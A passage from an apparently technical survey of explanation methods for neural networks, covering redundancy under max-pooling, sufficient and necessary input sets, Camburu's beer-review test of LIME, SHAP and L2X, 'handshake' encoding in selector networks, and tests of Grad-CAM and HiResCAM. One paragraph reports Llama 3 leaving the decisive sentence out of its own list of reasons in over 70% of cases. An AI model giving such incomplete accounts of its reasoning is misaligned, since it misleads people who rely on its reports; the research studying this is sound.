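Masking the whole phrase "superb acting" lowers B by 2.1, although the phrase supplied 2.4. The maximum now comes from "plot but", an accidental match that scores 0.3 and includes the word "but", which contributed nothing to the original output. In general, masking a winning window can lower a filter's maximum by no more than that window's lead over the best window that the masking leaves untouched.

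Setting the pooled value to 0, which Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze call inhibiting the filter, prevents the runner-up's value from taking its place. This measures how much the network relied on the number the phrase supplied, whereas masking measures how much it relied on the phrase being in the sentence. The two results differ by only 0.3 here, but they can differ completely when the same point appears twice in a text.

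### The same evidence twice

Suppose a review reads "superb acting and superb acting", "and" scores 0 in every slot, and no other window scores as high as 2.4 on filter B. The two copies of "superb acting" tie for the maximum, so masking either one changes nothing, while masking both lowers the maximum to 0. Leave-one-out tests, which remove one phrase at a time, would give each copy a score of 0, although B's entire value came from this phrase.

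*Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules* (2019) interprets max-pooling as a test of whether a certain kind of phrase occurs anywhere in the text, so a second copy adds nothing because the first already satisfies the test. The Shapley value sensibly divides the credit by giving each copy 1.2, but either copy changes the score by 2.4 if the other is absent and by 0 if it is present.

Recent studies have found the same weakness in other kinds of model. In an artificial forecasting task with two redundant inputs, *TempShap* (2026) found that leave-one-out credited the pair with only about half of their joint effect. *Jevidence* (2026) tested question answering on documents in which people had marked the evidence, and found that leave-one-out scores agreed well with the marks only where removing a single marked piece of text shifted the model's prediction. Redundancy would produce this pattern,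 though agreement with human marks tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

### Selected points that the network could do without

Point clouds contain a great deal of redundancy too. According to *Learning to Sample*, an average of 429 of an object's 1,024 points were critical in the plain version of PointNet. When the researchers removed every critical point and classified the objects from the points that were left, accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%. (The 89.2% matches the version with alignment networks, so the two results may come from different versions.)

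So the network can usually recognise an object from points that contributed nothing to its original classification. Nearby points can replace the missing ones. The researchers add that the network needs far fewer than 1,024 pooled numbers to tell 40 types of object apart, so many different sets of pooled numbers lead to the same class. They also trained a second network to choose small samples of points that PointNet would classify correctly. With 32 points, PointNet's accuracy was 34.2 percentage points higher on these samples than on evenly spread ones, yet they contained no more of the critical points than a random sample would.

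Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, removed 200 of the 1,024 points in three ways. The first method removed points at random. The second removed the critical points that supplied the most maxima, a few at a time, and identified the critical points again after each batch. The third used a gradient to estimate how much the network's error would grow if a point moved to the centre of the object, and removed the highest-scoring points five at a time. To check whether moving points to the centre could stand in for deleting them, they compared deleting 100 points with moving them to the centre. The network gave the same class in over 95% of cases.

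| How the 200 points were chosen | Accuracy, 40 object types | Accuracy, handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.7% | 94.8% |
| Most maxima, recounted after each batch | 58.1% | 80.0% |
| Gradient score, recalculated after each batch | 44.3% | 49.2% |

Removing 200 critical points did much more damage here than removing all of them did in *Learning to Sample*, probably because the critical points were recounted after each batch. Removing them all at once leaves their runners-up in place. With a recount, the runners-up become critical and the next batch removes them too. The gradient method went further by removing clusters of points that made up whole parts of an object, such as the base of a lamp, which left no close neighbours to replace them.

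Zheng and colleagues conclude that their score measures importance more accurately than the critical set does. Like Levi and Gilboa's score, theirs is more accurate at predicting the damage from removing many points, but no more accurate at identifying which points contributed to the original output.

### Necessary and sufficient groups

If testing single words is misleading, we can test groups of words instead. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze start with the positive windows, which are the selected windows that favour the predicted class. A group of these is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same after they inhibit all the other positive windows. A single positive window is necessary if inhibiting it changes the class. To find a sufficient group, they inhibit the positive windows one at a time, starting with the least relevant, for as long as the class stays the same.

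They insist that the windows that count against the class stay in place, because without them almost any evidence for the class would be sufficient. In the running example, "superb" alone gives B a value of 1.6. That would be enough if "dull plot" were absent, but it is less than A's 1.8, so only the full phrase "superb acting" is sufficient.

For the question "How tall is the building?", their network predicted that the answer would be a number. "How tall" was sufficient for this prediction, but no window was necessary, because the other positive windows could support the prediction without it. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) uses the term "sufficient but unnecessary cause" for such cases. The test also exposed a fault in a sentiment network, which classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative. "Not" was necessary for this classification,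 and when the researchers deleted it, the network classified the rest of the sentence as positive.

Sufficient and necessary groups can look very different. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) compared them on brain scans in which a network had detected bleeding. The sufficient regions covered one or two of the haemorrhages in a scan but never all. The necessary regions covered at least part of every haemorrhage, because any left visible could still support the diagnosis. A doctor who saw only the sufficient region might wrongly conclude that the network had missed the other haemorrhages.

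Both kinds of group depend on the choice of reference, as scores for single inputs do. In one scan, masking all the haemorrhages lowered the network's output to about 0.64. This counted as removing the evidence because the network also outputs 0.64 for the average of all scans.

A sufficient group may also stop being sufficient when more of the original input is restored. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found that a network classified a photograph as a ladybird and still did so when all but a small set of pixels were blacked out. Restoring at most 20 more pixels changed the class to a newt. For a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels kept the class, but the network's confidence fell from 0.6 for the full image to 0.04. Ruling out a change of class requires a proof that covers every value the other pixels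 could have.

An output usually has more than one sufficient set of inputs, and the search method affects which one a user sees. When Kelly and Chockler ranked pixels by their own method, the sufficient sets they found averaged about 4% of the image, compared with about 14% when they used LIME's ranking. They also prove that checking whether a set meets their definitions is co-NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large input. In practice, researchers use approximate searches that may miss smaller sets.

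Even a complete list of sufficient groups would not show which one the network used. If two phrases are identical, there may be no basis for picking one over the other. *MCIR* (2026), which scores inputs by the information they add to a chosen set of related inputs, cannot distinguish an original from an exact duplicate without further knowledge of the model's structure. A trace of the text network provides that knowledge but only confirms that the two copies tied.

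When the phrases differ, the trace can be used to identify which one produced a filter's value. In "superb acting and brilliant acting", the first phrase scores 2.4 on filter B and the second scores 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2. Filter B's value of 2.4 therefore came from "superb acting" alone, but it would have been only 0.2 lower without that phrase. If nothing in the sentence gives filter A a high score, either phrase is sufficient for a positive classification and neither is necessary.

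## Testing explanation methods on words known to have no effect

A selection trace checks one explanation of one output. To judge how far an explanation method can be trusted in general, researchers need many inputs for which they already know part of the correct explanation. Simple models such as decision trees, or artificial data with a known rule, can provide these, but a method that works on them may fail on a large network trained on real text. Another common approach assumes that an accurate model must rely on sensible evidence. One such test takes a network that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, and counts an explanation as correct if it highlights the subject of the sentence. But the network may have used some other clue, so this only tests whether the explanation is plausible.

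Camburu and colleagues avoided the assumption by choosing a network, trained on real reviews, that selects some of the words before it predicts anything.

### A network that selects words before it predicts

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced this network in 2016. Its generator takes in a whole review, gives each word a probability of selection, and selects those with a probability of at least 0.5. The encoder then predicts the rating from the selected words alone. The two parts train together, without labels for which words to select. Training minimizes the error in the predicted rating, plus penalties for selecting many words and for selecting scattered words instead of a phrase.

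Camburu and colleagues trained three of these networks on about 100,000 beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, to predict the ratings for appearance, aroma and palate. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

As with max-pooling, the later steps receive only what an earlier step selected. But whether the generator selects a word can depend on the entire review, whereas a window's score depended only on its own words. An unselected word can therefore still affect the rating by changing which other words the generator selects.

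### The handshake and its filter

Camburu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical network that applies the first of these rules that fits:

| The text contains | Words selected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | 0.1 |
| "good" | "good" | 0.8 |
| none of these | none | 0.5 |

For "The movie was very good", the generator selects "very" and the encoder returns 1. The encoder never receives "good", but without that word in the sentence, the score would have been 0.5. The generator selects "very" only when "good" follows, so the encoder can treat "very" as a code for the whole phrase. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake. Training doesn't prevent it, and the penalty on the number of selected words encourages it, because the penalty is smaller for one word than for two.

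To remove handshakes, they ran the network again on the selected words alone and kept a review only if the generator selected all of those words again. Given only "very", the hypothetical network selects nothing and returns 0.5, so the filter discards "The movie was very good". "The movie was good" passes because the generator selects "good" both times.

The proof takes three lines. S(x) stands for the words that the generator selects from a text x.

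```
score(x)     =  encoder( S(x) )
score(S(x))  =  encoder( S(S(x)) )
if S(S(x)) = S(x), then score(S(x)) = score(x)
```

If a review passes the filter, removing all its unselected words at once leaves the score unchanged. Camburu and colleagues concluded that each of those words contributed nothing to the score.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because two unselected words can cancel each other out. Suppose we add a rule to the top of the table that makes the network select "good" and return 0.8 for any text containing "not only good". "The movie was not only good" then passes the filter, since "good" alone leads to the same selection and score. But if we delete "only", the text contains "not good" and the score drops to 0.1, so the score did depend on "only" while "not" was present. Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), makes the weaker claim that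 the selected words are sufficient, and warns that texts with cancelling words can still pass the filter. Removing each unselected word separately would show that "only" matters, but would miss cancellations that appear only when two or more words are removed together.

The filter also discards many harmless reviews. The generator might select "a smooth finish" from a full review but only "smooth finish" when it receives the phrase alone, with almost no change in the rating. Camburu and colleagues had no easy way to distinguish such cases from handshakes, so they discarded both. They noticed that the two ratings were often very close even when the selection had changed, so the 72% of reviews that the filter removed for aroma did not necessarily all involve handshakes.

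### Words that clearly matter

Some of the selected words may not matter either. The penalty on scattered selections can lead the generator to include "the" or "a" just to keep a phrase in one piece. An explanation method that ranks such a word below an unselected one is not necessarily wrong.

Camburu and colleagues removed each selected word in turn from the encoder's input. They counted a word as clearly relevant if removing it changed the rating by at least 0.1, which is one step on the reviewers' scale. They did not rerun the generator, so it could not select another word to replace the missing one. They put selected words below this threshold in a "don't know" group, since a word may matter only in combination with others. They dropped reviews with no clearly relevant words.

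| | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded by the handshake filter | 15.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% |
| Of the rest, discarded for lack of a clearly relevant word | 73.2% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Reviews left | 20,508 | 7,621 | 16,494 |
| Average length in words | 145 | 139 | 153 |
| Average number of selected words | 16.9 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Average number of clearly relevant words | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

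For the remaining reviews, Camburu and colleagues state that any correct ranking must place every clearly relevant word above every word the generator did not select. They also state that the top-ranked word must be one the generator selected, which follows from the first condition because each review contains at least one clearly relevant word.

### Error rates of LIME, SHAP and L2X

Camburu and colleagues tested three explanation methods. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's scores on altered texts. SHAP fits the same kind of formula, but according to *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021), it weights the altered texts by a procedure based on Shapley values, while LIME weights them by a rule of thumb. L2X trains a network to select a fixed number of words, K, from which a second network can best predict the model's output.

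They measured three kinds of error: how often a method ranked an unselected word first, how often it ranked at least one unselected word above a clearly relevant one, and the average number of unselected words it ranked above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant word.

| Error | Aspect | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected word ranked first | Appearance | 4.24% | 4.74% | 6.58% |
| | Aroma | 14.79% | 4.24% | 12.95% |
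| | Palate | 2.92% | 2.65% | 12.77% |
| At least one wrong order | Appearance | 24.39% | 16.81% | 28.85% |
| | Aroma | 32.08% | 13.53% | 31.61% |
| | Palate | 13.93% | 9.20% | 29.83% |
| Average number of misplaced words | Appearance | 7.02 | 1.16 | 3.54 |
| | Aroma | 12.74 | 0.83 | 4.41 |
| | Palate | 3.48 | 9.25 | 3.70 |

All three methods did far better than chance. The generator selected only about a tenth of the words, so a random ranking would put an unselected word first in roughly nine reviews out of ten. Still, LIME made this mistake in about one aroma review in seven, and L2X made it in about one review in eight for both aroma and palate.

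The averages in the last three rows don't show how widely the number of misplaced words varies between reviews. LIME's average of 7.02 for appearance has a standard deviation of 24.12, so a minority of reviews with very poor rankings account for most of the misplaced words. SHAP's average of 9.25 for palate is probably a misprint. SHAP made an error in only 9.2% of those reviews, so the reviews with errors would need to average about 100 misplaced words each, and the standard deviation would have to be at least 29, but the published value is 9.70.

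In one palate review, the generator selected only the word "gorgeous". LIME gave it a weight of almost zero, and L2X left it out of its top five. Both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" (the foam that clings to the glass) highly, although the encoder received neither word. Someone judging the explanations by eye might well have preferred these two words, because "mouthfeel" is more obviously related to palate than "gorgeous" is.

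### Whether the test is fair

The test is designed for selective explanations, but LIME and SHAP produce additive ones, which also credit words that the model would have used if others had been missing. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) traces this to the original purpose of Shapley values, which was to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members, including those who could have won a lot without the others. By that standard, an unselected word can rightly rank above a clearly relevant one, as "nice" ranked above "very" in the earlier film-review example.

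The review with "gorgeous" may be an example. If "gorgeous" is removed from the review itself, the generator can select other words, and the rating may hardly change. LIME, which alters the whole review, would then correctly show that the rating barely depended on "gorgeous", while the test, which removes the word only from the encoder's input, shows a large effect.

So the error rates do not show how often LIME and SHAP fail at their own task. However, it is fair to count these cases as errors if someone presents the scores as a list of the words the model used, which is how many readers will interpret a highlighted text. To make the test fairer to additive methods, Camburu also suggests running the network on the unselected words alone and discarding the review if the rating differs from the one for an empty text. A difference would show that some unselected word can affect the rating when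 the selected ones are absent. This check would still miss a word that has an effect only alongside a selected one. For example, if the network responds to "nice" only when "tastes" is present, and "tastes" was selected, then "nice" will have no effect among the unselected words.

L2X's errors can't be excused in this way, because it aims for a small sufficient set. SHAP still did better than L2X on eight of the nine measures, and LIME did better on five. Camburu offers two possible explanations. The generator may have selected most of the redundant words, or the reviews may have contained none, in which case the test would be as valid for additive explanations as for selective ones. L2X also needs K to be set in advance, which is a major limitation because in real use nobody knows how many words a model relied on. Here K was the average number of words that people had highlighted in a sample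 of the reviews, which was 23 for appearance, 18 for aroma and 13 for palate. The generator selected fewer words than that for every aspect.

A low error rate would not show that a method is faithful. Most of the reviews have only one clearly relevant word, and a method that ranks this word first makes no errors even if it puts the other 140 or so in a random order. The sample is also unusual. Only about a fifth of the appearance and palate reviews and an eighth of the aroma reviews remained after both rounds of discarding, and every remaining review contains a word that can shift the rating by itself. Methods may do worse on reviews where the evidence is spread over many words. Camburu and colleagues therefore describe the test as necessary but not sufficient. A high error rate is still evidence that a method is a poor guide to the words the network used.

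### Handshakes inside explanation methods

L2X may have a more basic problem, because its selector and predictor train together, as in the beer network. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor then identified the digit correctly 96% of the time, though one pixel contains almost no information about the digit. The selector had in effect classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel, for example one location for a 3 and another for a 7.

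Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours this. The best solution selects at most one pixel per image when the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of pixels selected. They also prove that such methods tend to leave out inputs that only determine which other inputs matter. For example, if a blood test for heart damage is abnormal, a heart scan best indicates a patient's risk of death, but if the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can pick the right image each time without ever selecting the blood test, because the choice of image already reveals the test result.

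To detect these codes, they trained a separate evaluator on randomly chosen parts of the input. A random choice carries no information about the class, so the evaluator can learn only from the values of the pixels it receives. The common alternative of retraining a predictor on the explanation method's own selections does not work, because the new predictor can learn the code too.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this idea into a general definition. An explanation is encoding if, for someone who already knows the values of the selected inputs, the fact that the method selected them gives further information about the label:

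```
P( label | selected values, and the method selected these inputs )
   is not equal to   P( label | selected values )
```

The "very good" handshake fits the definition. A review that contains "very" could be favourable or unfavourable, but the generator selects "very" only when the next word is "good". *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses a similar definition and treats information about the label separately from information about the unselected inputs.

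Puli and colleagues also found that random training does not fully solve the problem. They built images from four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined whether the upper or the lower animal picture set the label. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' improved method, selected the correct animal picture in every image but never the colour patch. It was allowed to select only one patch, so it could not have shown both, but a user would still have had no way to know that the colour mattered.

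The same thing happened when they asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge film reviews and list the words behind its judgement. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the two adjectives. For a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, the model listed only "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it", and only "resplendent" when it ended with the instruction. The final sentence evidently determined which adjective the model used, but the model left that sentence out of its list in more than 70% of cases, although the prompt told it to include every word it based its selection on.

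### Models that predict only from selected text

Instead of explaining a finished model, researchers can build one whose explanation is the text it receives. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, do this in three steps with a method called FRESH:

1. Train a network on full texts and use any explanation method to score the words.
2. Extract the highest-scoring words, or the phrase of a fixed length with the highest total score.
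3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone, and use only this classifier for predictions.

The scores in the first step need not be faithful to the first network, because the final classifier receives only the extract. No other word can contribute directly to its prediction. FRESH also avoids training two parts together, which is difficult because each word is either selected or left out, with nothing in between. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, FRESH predicted more accurately than models whose parts were trained together.

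The guarantee covers the classifier but not the choice of extract. The first network takes in the full text, so unselected words can affect which words end up in the extract, and the classifier may learn to use any pattern in those choices. Because the extractor gets no feedback from the classifier, training does not push the two to coordinate, but they could still end up doing so. The extract also explains only the new classifier and does not show what drove the original network's output.

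Researchers still work on models that train a generator, which selects words from the input, together with a predictor, which classifies the input from those words. One reason is what *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls "certification of exclusion", the guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. The paper's own example shows that this guarantee can mean little. The generator selected only a full stop from a favourable review of a beer's appearance, and the predictor correctly classed the review as positive. A full stop carries no information about beer, so the information must have come from the generator's decision to select it. Liu, Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an especially striking case.

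They also made a generator select 10% of each text without regard to the label, and trained a predictor on the selections. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training texts, whereas a predictor trained on full texts reached about 58% on the same selections. This is weaker evidence of a handshake, because the first predictor did not stay that accurate on new texts. It mainly shows how readily a predictor learns from words that have no real connection with the label.

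Camburu and colleagues' filter might not catch the full stop. Suppose that the generator selects a full stop unless it finds something negative in the review. Given only the full stop, it would find nothing negative and select the full stop again, so the review would pass the filter, even though the network had checked every other word for complaints. Liu and colleagues look for such signals with a third network, the attacker, which selects words from a review to make the predictor choose the wrong class. If a full stop taken from a negative review leads to a positive prediction, the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. They then train the predictor to give every class the same probability when given the attacker's selections, so that selecting a full stop no longer helps the predictor classify the review.

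## Testing heatmaps on networks with known dependencies

Camburu and colleagues could test explanation methods on a text network because it selects some words before it predicts anything. Ordinary image classifiers make no such selection, so nobody knows in advance which pixels of a photograph had no effect. Researchers have therefore built image networks so that they know which pixels can affect the output, by cutting a network off from part of the image, keeping several images in a grid separate, or setting every weight by hand. If a heatmap highlights pixels that cannot affect the output of such a network, the explanation method is at fault, not the model.

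### One weight for each feature map

Many of these tests concern Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. It explains convolutional networks, which slide filters across an image much as the text network slid them along a sentence. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. Later layers apply filters to these maps. After the last convolutional layer, many networks have one or more dense layers, in which every unit has a separate weight for each position of each map.

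Grad-CAM takes five steps:

1. Run the network and store the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score, before the softmax, with respect to every number in these maps.
3. Average the gradients over all positions of a map, which gives one weight for each map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the maps, and set negative totals to 0.
5. Enlarge the resulting grid, which may be only 14 by 14, to the size of the image.

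In symbols, with y for the class score and A^k_ij for the number at position (i, j) of map k:

```
weight_k    =  average over all (i,j) of  dy / dA^k_ij
heatmap_ij  =  ReLU( sum over k of  weight_k * A^k_ij )
```

The averaging in the third step discards information about which positions the later layers use, although Selvaraju and colleagues presented the method as more faithful to the model than its predecessors. Suppose a network has a single feature map with two positions, and its class score is the number at the top position.

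| | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the feature map | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient of the class score | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (number × average gradient of 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Number × its own gradient | 2 | 0 |

The class score is 2, and all of it comes from the top position. Grad-CAM still scores the bottom position higher because the filter responded more strongly there.

A real network has hundreds of maps, some with positive weights and some with negative ones, so these errors might cancel. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied this in a small network with one convolutional layer, a max-pooling layer over small squares of each map, and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the maps to 0 and drew all other weights at random. They proved that if the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected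 score is positive at every position where the image is not completely black, including in the lower half.

This result holds only on average over random draws of the weights. At any given position in the lower half, the sum in the fourth step is as likely to be negative as positive. The expected score is positive only because ReLU removes the negative sums, so the position would light up in only about half of all draws. A trained network's weights are also no longer random, so the authors tested a trained network too.

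### Blocking the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues started from VGG16, an older image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three dense ones. They removed its last max-pooling layer, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 positions. In the first dense layer, they set all weights for the bottom nine rows of these maps to 0 and kept them at 0 while training the network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

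The blocked part of the image is smaller than the blocked part of the maps. Each position in the last maps depends on a wide area of pixels, called its receptive field, so the five open rows still carry information from well down the image. Tracing the connections back through every layer shows that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of new photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block.

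Testing whether heatmaps highlight the blocked rows requires images with something there to highlight. STACK-MIX contains 100 images, each made by placing the bottom strip of one animal photograph under the upper part of another photograph of the same species. STACK-GEN, a more natural set, contains 100 pictures from an image generator, each showing one animal on top of another of its kind and cropped so that the lower animal falls mostly within the blocked rows.

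They then divided the size of the heatmap in the blocked rows by the size of the whole heatmap, measuring size as the square root of the sum of the squared values. The resulting percentages differ from ordinary shares of the total, so a completely even heatmap would score about 49%, the square root of 24%, rather than 24%.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
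| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of each map | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active positions more | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | Class score after using the map to mask the image | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the class score after setting the map to 0 | 21.0% | 20.8% |
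| Opti-CAM | Weights that maximize the class score of the masked image | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern in the maps, without the class score | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Seven of the eight methods highlighted pixels that could not have affected the classification. EigenCAM put slightly more weight on the blocked rows than an even heatmap would. It ignores the dense layers, so its heatmap can't reflect which rows they use. The other six put less weight on the blocked rows than an even heatmap would, but they still visibly highlighted part of the lower animal. Grad-CAM's result varied considerably from image to image, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points.

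Ablation-CAM sets a whole map to 0 and measures the drop in the class score. This changes the score only through the open rows, so the drop correctly measures how much the network relied on that map. But the method then applies this one weight to the entire map, which credits the blocked rows with an effect that came from the open ones.

Anyone with access to a network's weights can run a similar test without retraining. Setting the weights on the connections from a region to 0 removes that region's effect on the output, even if the network then classifies poorly. Retraining is still useful because it shows that the fault also appears in a network that classifies well.

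### Exact scores on a coarse grid

HiResCAM avoids the fault by leaving out the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), who proposed it in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each number in a feature map by its own gradient and then add up the maps. For a network with a single dense layer after the last convolutional layer, this reproduces the calculation of the class score:

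```
class score  =  b + sum over k,i,j of  w^k_ij * A^k_ij
heatmap_ij   =  sum over k of  w^k_ij * A^k_ij
```

Before any rescaling for display, the heatmap's cells therefore add up to the class score, apart from the constant b, as the words' shares did in the text network.

The proof doesn't cover networks with more than one dense layer, such as the masked VGG16. In that network, HiResCAM still gives the blocked rows of the maps exactly 0, because the gradient is 0 wherever all the weights are 0, but its scores in the open rows aren't guaranteed to be right. In many other networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer. These networks average each feature map over all positions before a single dense layer, so every position in a map has the same weight.

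To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin trained versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the averaging. Grad-CAM's heatmaps differed from the exact terms of the class score for all 20 types of object they tried, while HiResCAM's matched them, as they must by definition. But when people judged 250 pairs of heatmaps, they more often chose Grad-CAM's as more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's highlights also overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects.

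Grad-CAM would have scored best on overlap with the object, a common test, but overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Draelos and Carin give the example of a network that recognizes a train by its tracks, so a correct heatmap would highlight the tracks. They also show the opposite mistake on chest scans. Grad-CAM suggested that a network had identified lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who relied on the Grad-CAM heatmap might have dismissed a well-founded result.

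HiResCAM scored 0% in the test with blocked rows, but its heatmaps left blank many pixels that can affect the output. The gradient is 0 in the bottom nine rows of the feature maps, so the enlarged heatmap is blank from pixel row 89 down, which is over 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image is cut off from the output. Pixels in rows 89 to 170, more than a third of the image, can still affect the output because the convolutional layers carry information from them into the unblocked rows of the feature maps. A user who assumed that blank pixels had no effect could be wrong about every pixel in those rows.

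This second fault comes from the enlargement, not the weighting. The enlargement places each cell of the 14 by 14 grid over the pixels directly beneath it, although the cell's value depends on a much larger area. Draelos and Carin's proof applies to positions in the last feature maps, and all the methods in the table use an approximation to get from those positions to pixels.

### Disconnecting the cells of an image grid

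Blocking the same strip in every image tests only one place. The DiFull test can check any cell of a grid, and it works with networks that are already trained. Rao, Böhle and Schiele proposed it in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) and extended it to deeper networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023).

Testing heatmaps on networks with known dependencies improves on an earlier test, the grid pointing game. In that test, researchers arrange four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid, give the whole grid to the network, and ask for a heatmap of one class. They judge the heatmap by whether it highlights the cell that contains this class, but the network may use other cells too. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one cell can raise the score of the breed in another, so a heatmap that highlights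 both dogs may be correct.

DiFull removes this possibility. Each of the four images passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head (the final layers that turn feature maps into class scores), so the score for the top-left image depends on that image alone. Rao and colleagues also put an image of the same class in the bottom-right cell. A method that highlights everything typical of the class, whether or not the network used it, will mark both cells.

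They measure how well a heatmap keeps to the right cell by its localization score:

```
              sum of positive scores on the pixels in the cell
L(cell)  =  ---------------------------------------------------
              sum of positive scores on all pixels in the grid
```

A perfect heatmap scores 1, and a uniform one scores 0.25. The researchers mainly tested VGG19 and ResNet152, on images that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence. They produced 2,000 heatmaps for each method.

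| Method | Result on DiFull | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation | Near-perfect | The gradient for a disconnected cell is 0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Near-perfect | No relevance flows through a missing connection |
| Layer-CAM | Near-perfect | Each position has its own weight |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | Highlight both images of the repeated class | Each map has only one weight |
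| Occlusion | Near-perfect on pixels, slightly worse in later layers | Covering a disconnected cell changes nothing, but in the small later maps the covering patch often overlaps two cells |
| RISE | Good for about half of the images, noisy for the rest | Each random mask covers parts of several cells |

Input × Gradient multiplies every pixel by its gradient. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference image to the input image, which avoids some of the misleading zeros that saturated units cause. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in score, while RISE covers many random patches at once.

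The results for Grad-CAM and its relatives confirm those from the masked VGG16, this time on networks that nobody retrained for the test. But gradient-based methods were certain to get a near-perfect score, because a disconnected cell always has a gradient of 0. DiFull also doesn't test which pixels a heatmap highlights within the correct cell, so a heatmap that highlighted random pixels of the top-left image would score 1. Rao and colleagues therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient, as Camburu and colleagues said of theirs.

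Even layer-wise relevance propagation did well partly because of how the researchers built the network. Rao and colleagues added a layer with two extra units that each sum all the activity in the disconnected cells. One passes the sum on with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign, so they cancel and the network gives the same output as before for every image. But a common relevance rule, which sends relevance only through positive contributions, now moved nearly all of the relevance to the disconnected cells, even though they still could not change the output.

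The heatmap doesn't help a user who wants to know which parts of the picture affected the output. Someone could still defend it as a record of which numbers entered the sum, since the cells did take part in the new network's computation, though to no effect.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Before these experiments, researchers often preferred Grad-CAM to gradient methods because its heatmaps looked cleaner. Rao and colleagues point out that this comparison was unfair. People usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, where it explains only the classification head, but apply gradient methods to the pixels, where they must explain the entire network. The last feature maps already show where the network detected objects, so producing a tidy heatmap from them is much easier.

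The researchers therefore applied every method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. In the pointing game, where all cells are connected, most gradient methods did poorly at the pixels, and positive scores were almost as common outside the right cell as inside it. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly at earlier layers. The same pattern appeared in seven networks, so many of the apparent differences between methods came from the layers at which they were applied.

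Input × Gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same calculation as HiResCAM. It localizes about as well as Grad-CAM at that layer and does not highlight disconnected cells, so there is little reason to use Grad-CAM for networks that weight positions differently.

A second experiment shows how much a heatmap's clean appearance depends on its resolution. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel heatmaps from Integrated Gradients. On grids of 448 by 448 pixels, heatmaps with a blur 257 pixels wide did better in the pointing game on VGG19 than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they explained the whole network. The blur also spread some scores into neighbouring cells, which slightly lowered the result on DiFull. Blurring Input × Gradient worked on VGG19 but not on ResNet152 or on a version of VGG19 with batch normalization, a step that recentres the numbers between layers. A method's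 result on one type of network may therefore not hold for another.

### Counting coloured pixels with hand-set weights

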